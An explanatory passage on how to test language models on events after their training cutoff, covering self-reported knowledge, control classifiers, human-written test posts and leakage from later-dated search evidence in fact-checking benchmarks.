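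Asking a model whether it knows about an event is not a reliable way to find out whether the event is new to it. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini about 20 events and kept the eight that the model labeled unknown. One of the eight was "Murder, Homicide, and Violent-Crime Cases", a category that existed long before any training cutoff. Rumors about a new event can also be familiar. In a second check, the model was asked whether it had any basis for judging individual claims. It reported having none for only 17 percent of the claims about the 2024 World Economic Forum, because conspiracy stories about the forum were already old.

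The safest test events are those that happen after researchers have saved a fixed copy of the model. Even then, a lower score on later events could mean that their posts are harder to classify. A trained classifier can serve as a control if its training data end before both groups of test events. The loss due to missing knowledge is then roughly

(M_old − M_new) − (C_old − C_new)

M is the prompted model's accuracy, C is the control's, and "old" and "new" refer to events before and after the prompted model's cutoff. Suppose the prompted model's accuracy falls from 80 percent on old events to 68 percent on new ones, and the control's falls from 65 to 61 percent. The losses are 12 and 4 points, so about 8 points of the prompted model's loss would come from missing knowledge, if the harder posts affect both equally. Comparing M_new with C_new would also show which one to use on the next event.

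People rather than language models should write the test posts. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight leading models on questions about scientific papers published over 26 months. Scores fell after the cutoff on fill-in-the-blank questions that the researchers made from the papers, but not on questions that a language model wrote from the same papers. Language models wrote LiveFact's claims, so similar scores on them before and after a cutoff would not rule out an advantage from memory.

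For tasks that depend on truth, the test should be run both with and without search, because search can supply the missing knowledge. But pages published after a post may contain the answer. In another experiment by Lu and Setiawan, Qwen3-14B classified 75.3 percent of AVeriTeC claims correctly when given no evidence, 78.2 percent when given pages dated before the claim, and 84.4 percent when given all the pages in the dataset.

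About two thirds of the benefit of evidence therefore came from pages that were published later or had no reliable date. Lu and Setiawan found no page dated before the claim for 54 percent of the claims. For the rest, adding later or undated pages raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. They also point out that search engines' date filters let later pages through, so a fair test with search needs a saved collection of pages from the time of each post.

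DeVerna and colleagues found that web search gave only moderate gains on PolitiFact claims, even though the fact-checks were online. Supplying summaries of the fact-checks raised the best model's macro F1 to 0.90, but each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and no such verdict exists when a new rumor begins to spread.

Lu and Setiawan write that no dataset yet has dated evidence for claims made after a model's cutoff. LiveFact comes close, with dated evidence and monthly updates, but its claims are not real social-media posts. Testing a model on new events would be simpler for disaster and abuse posts, because people can usually label them without outside evidence. Researchers could label posts from a disaster after the model's release, then compare the prompted model with a classifier trained on earlier disasters.
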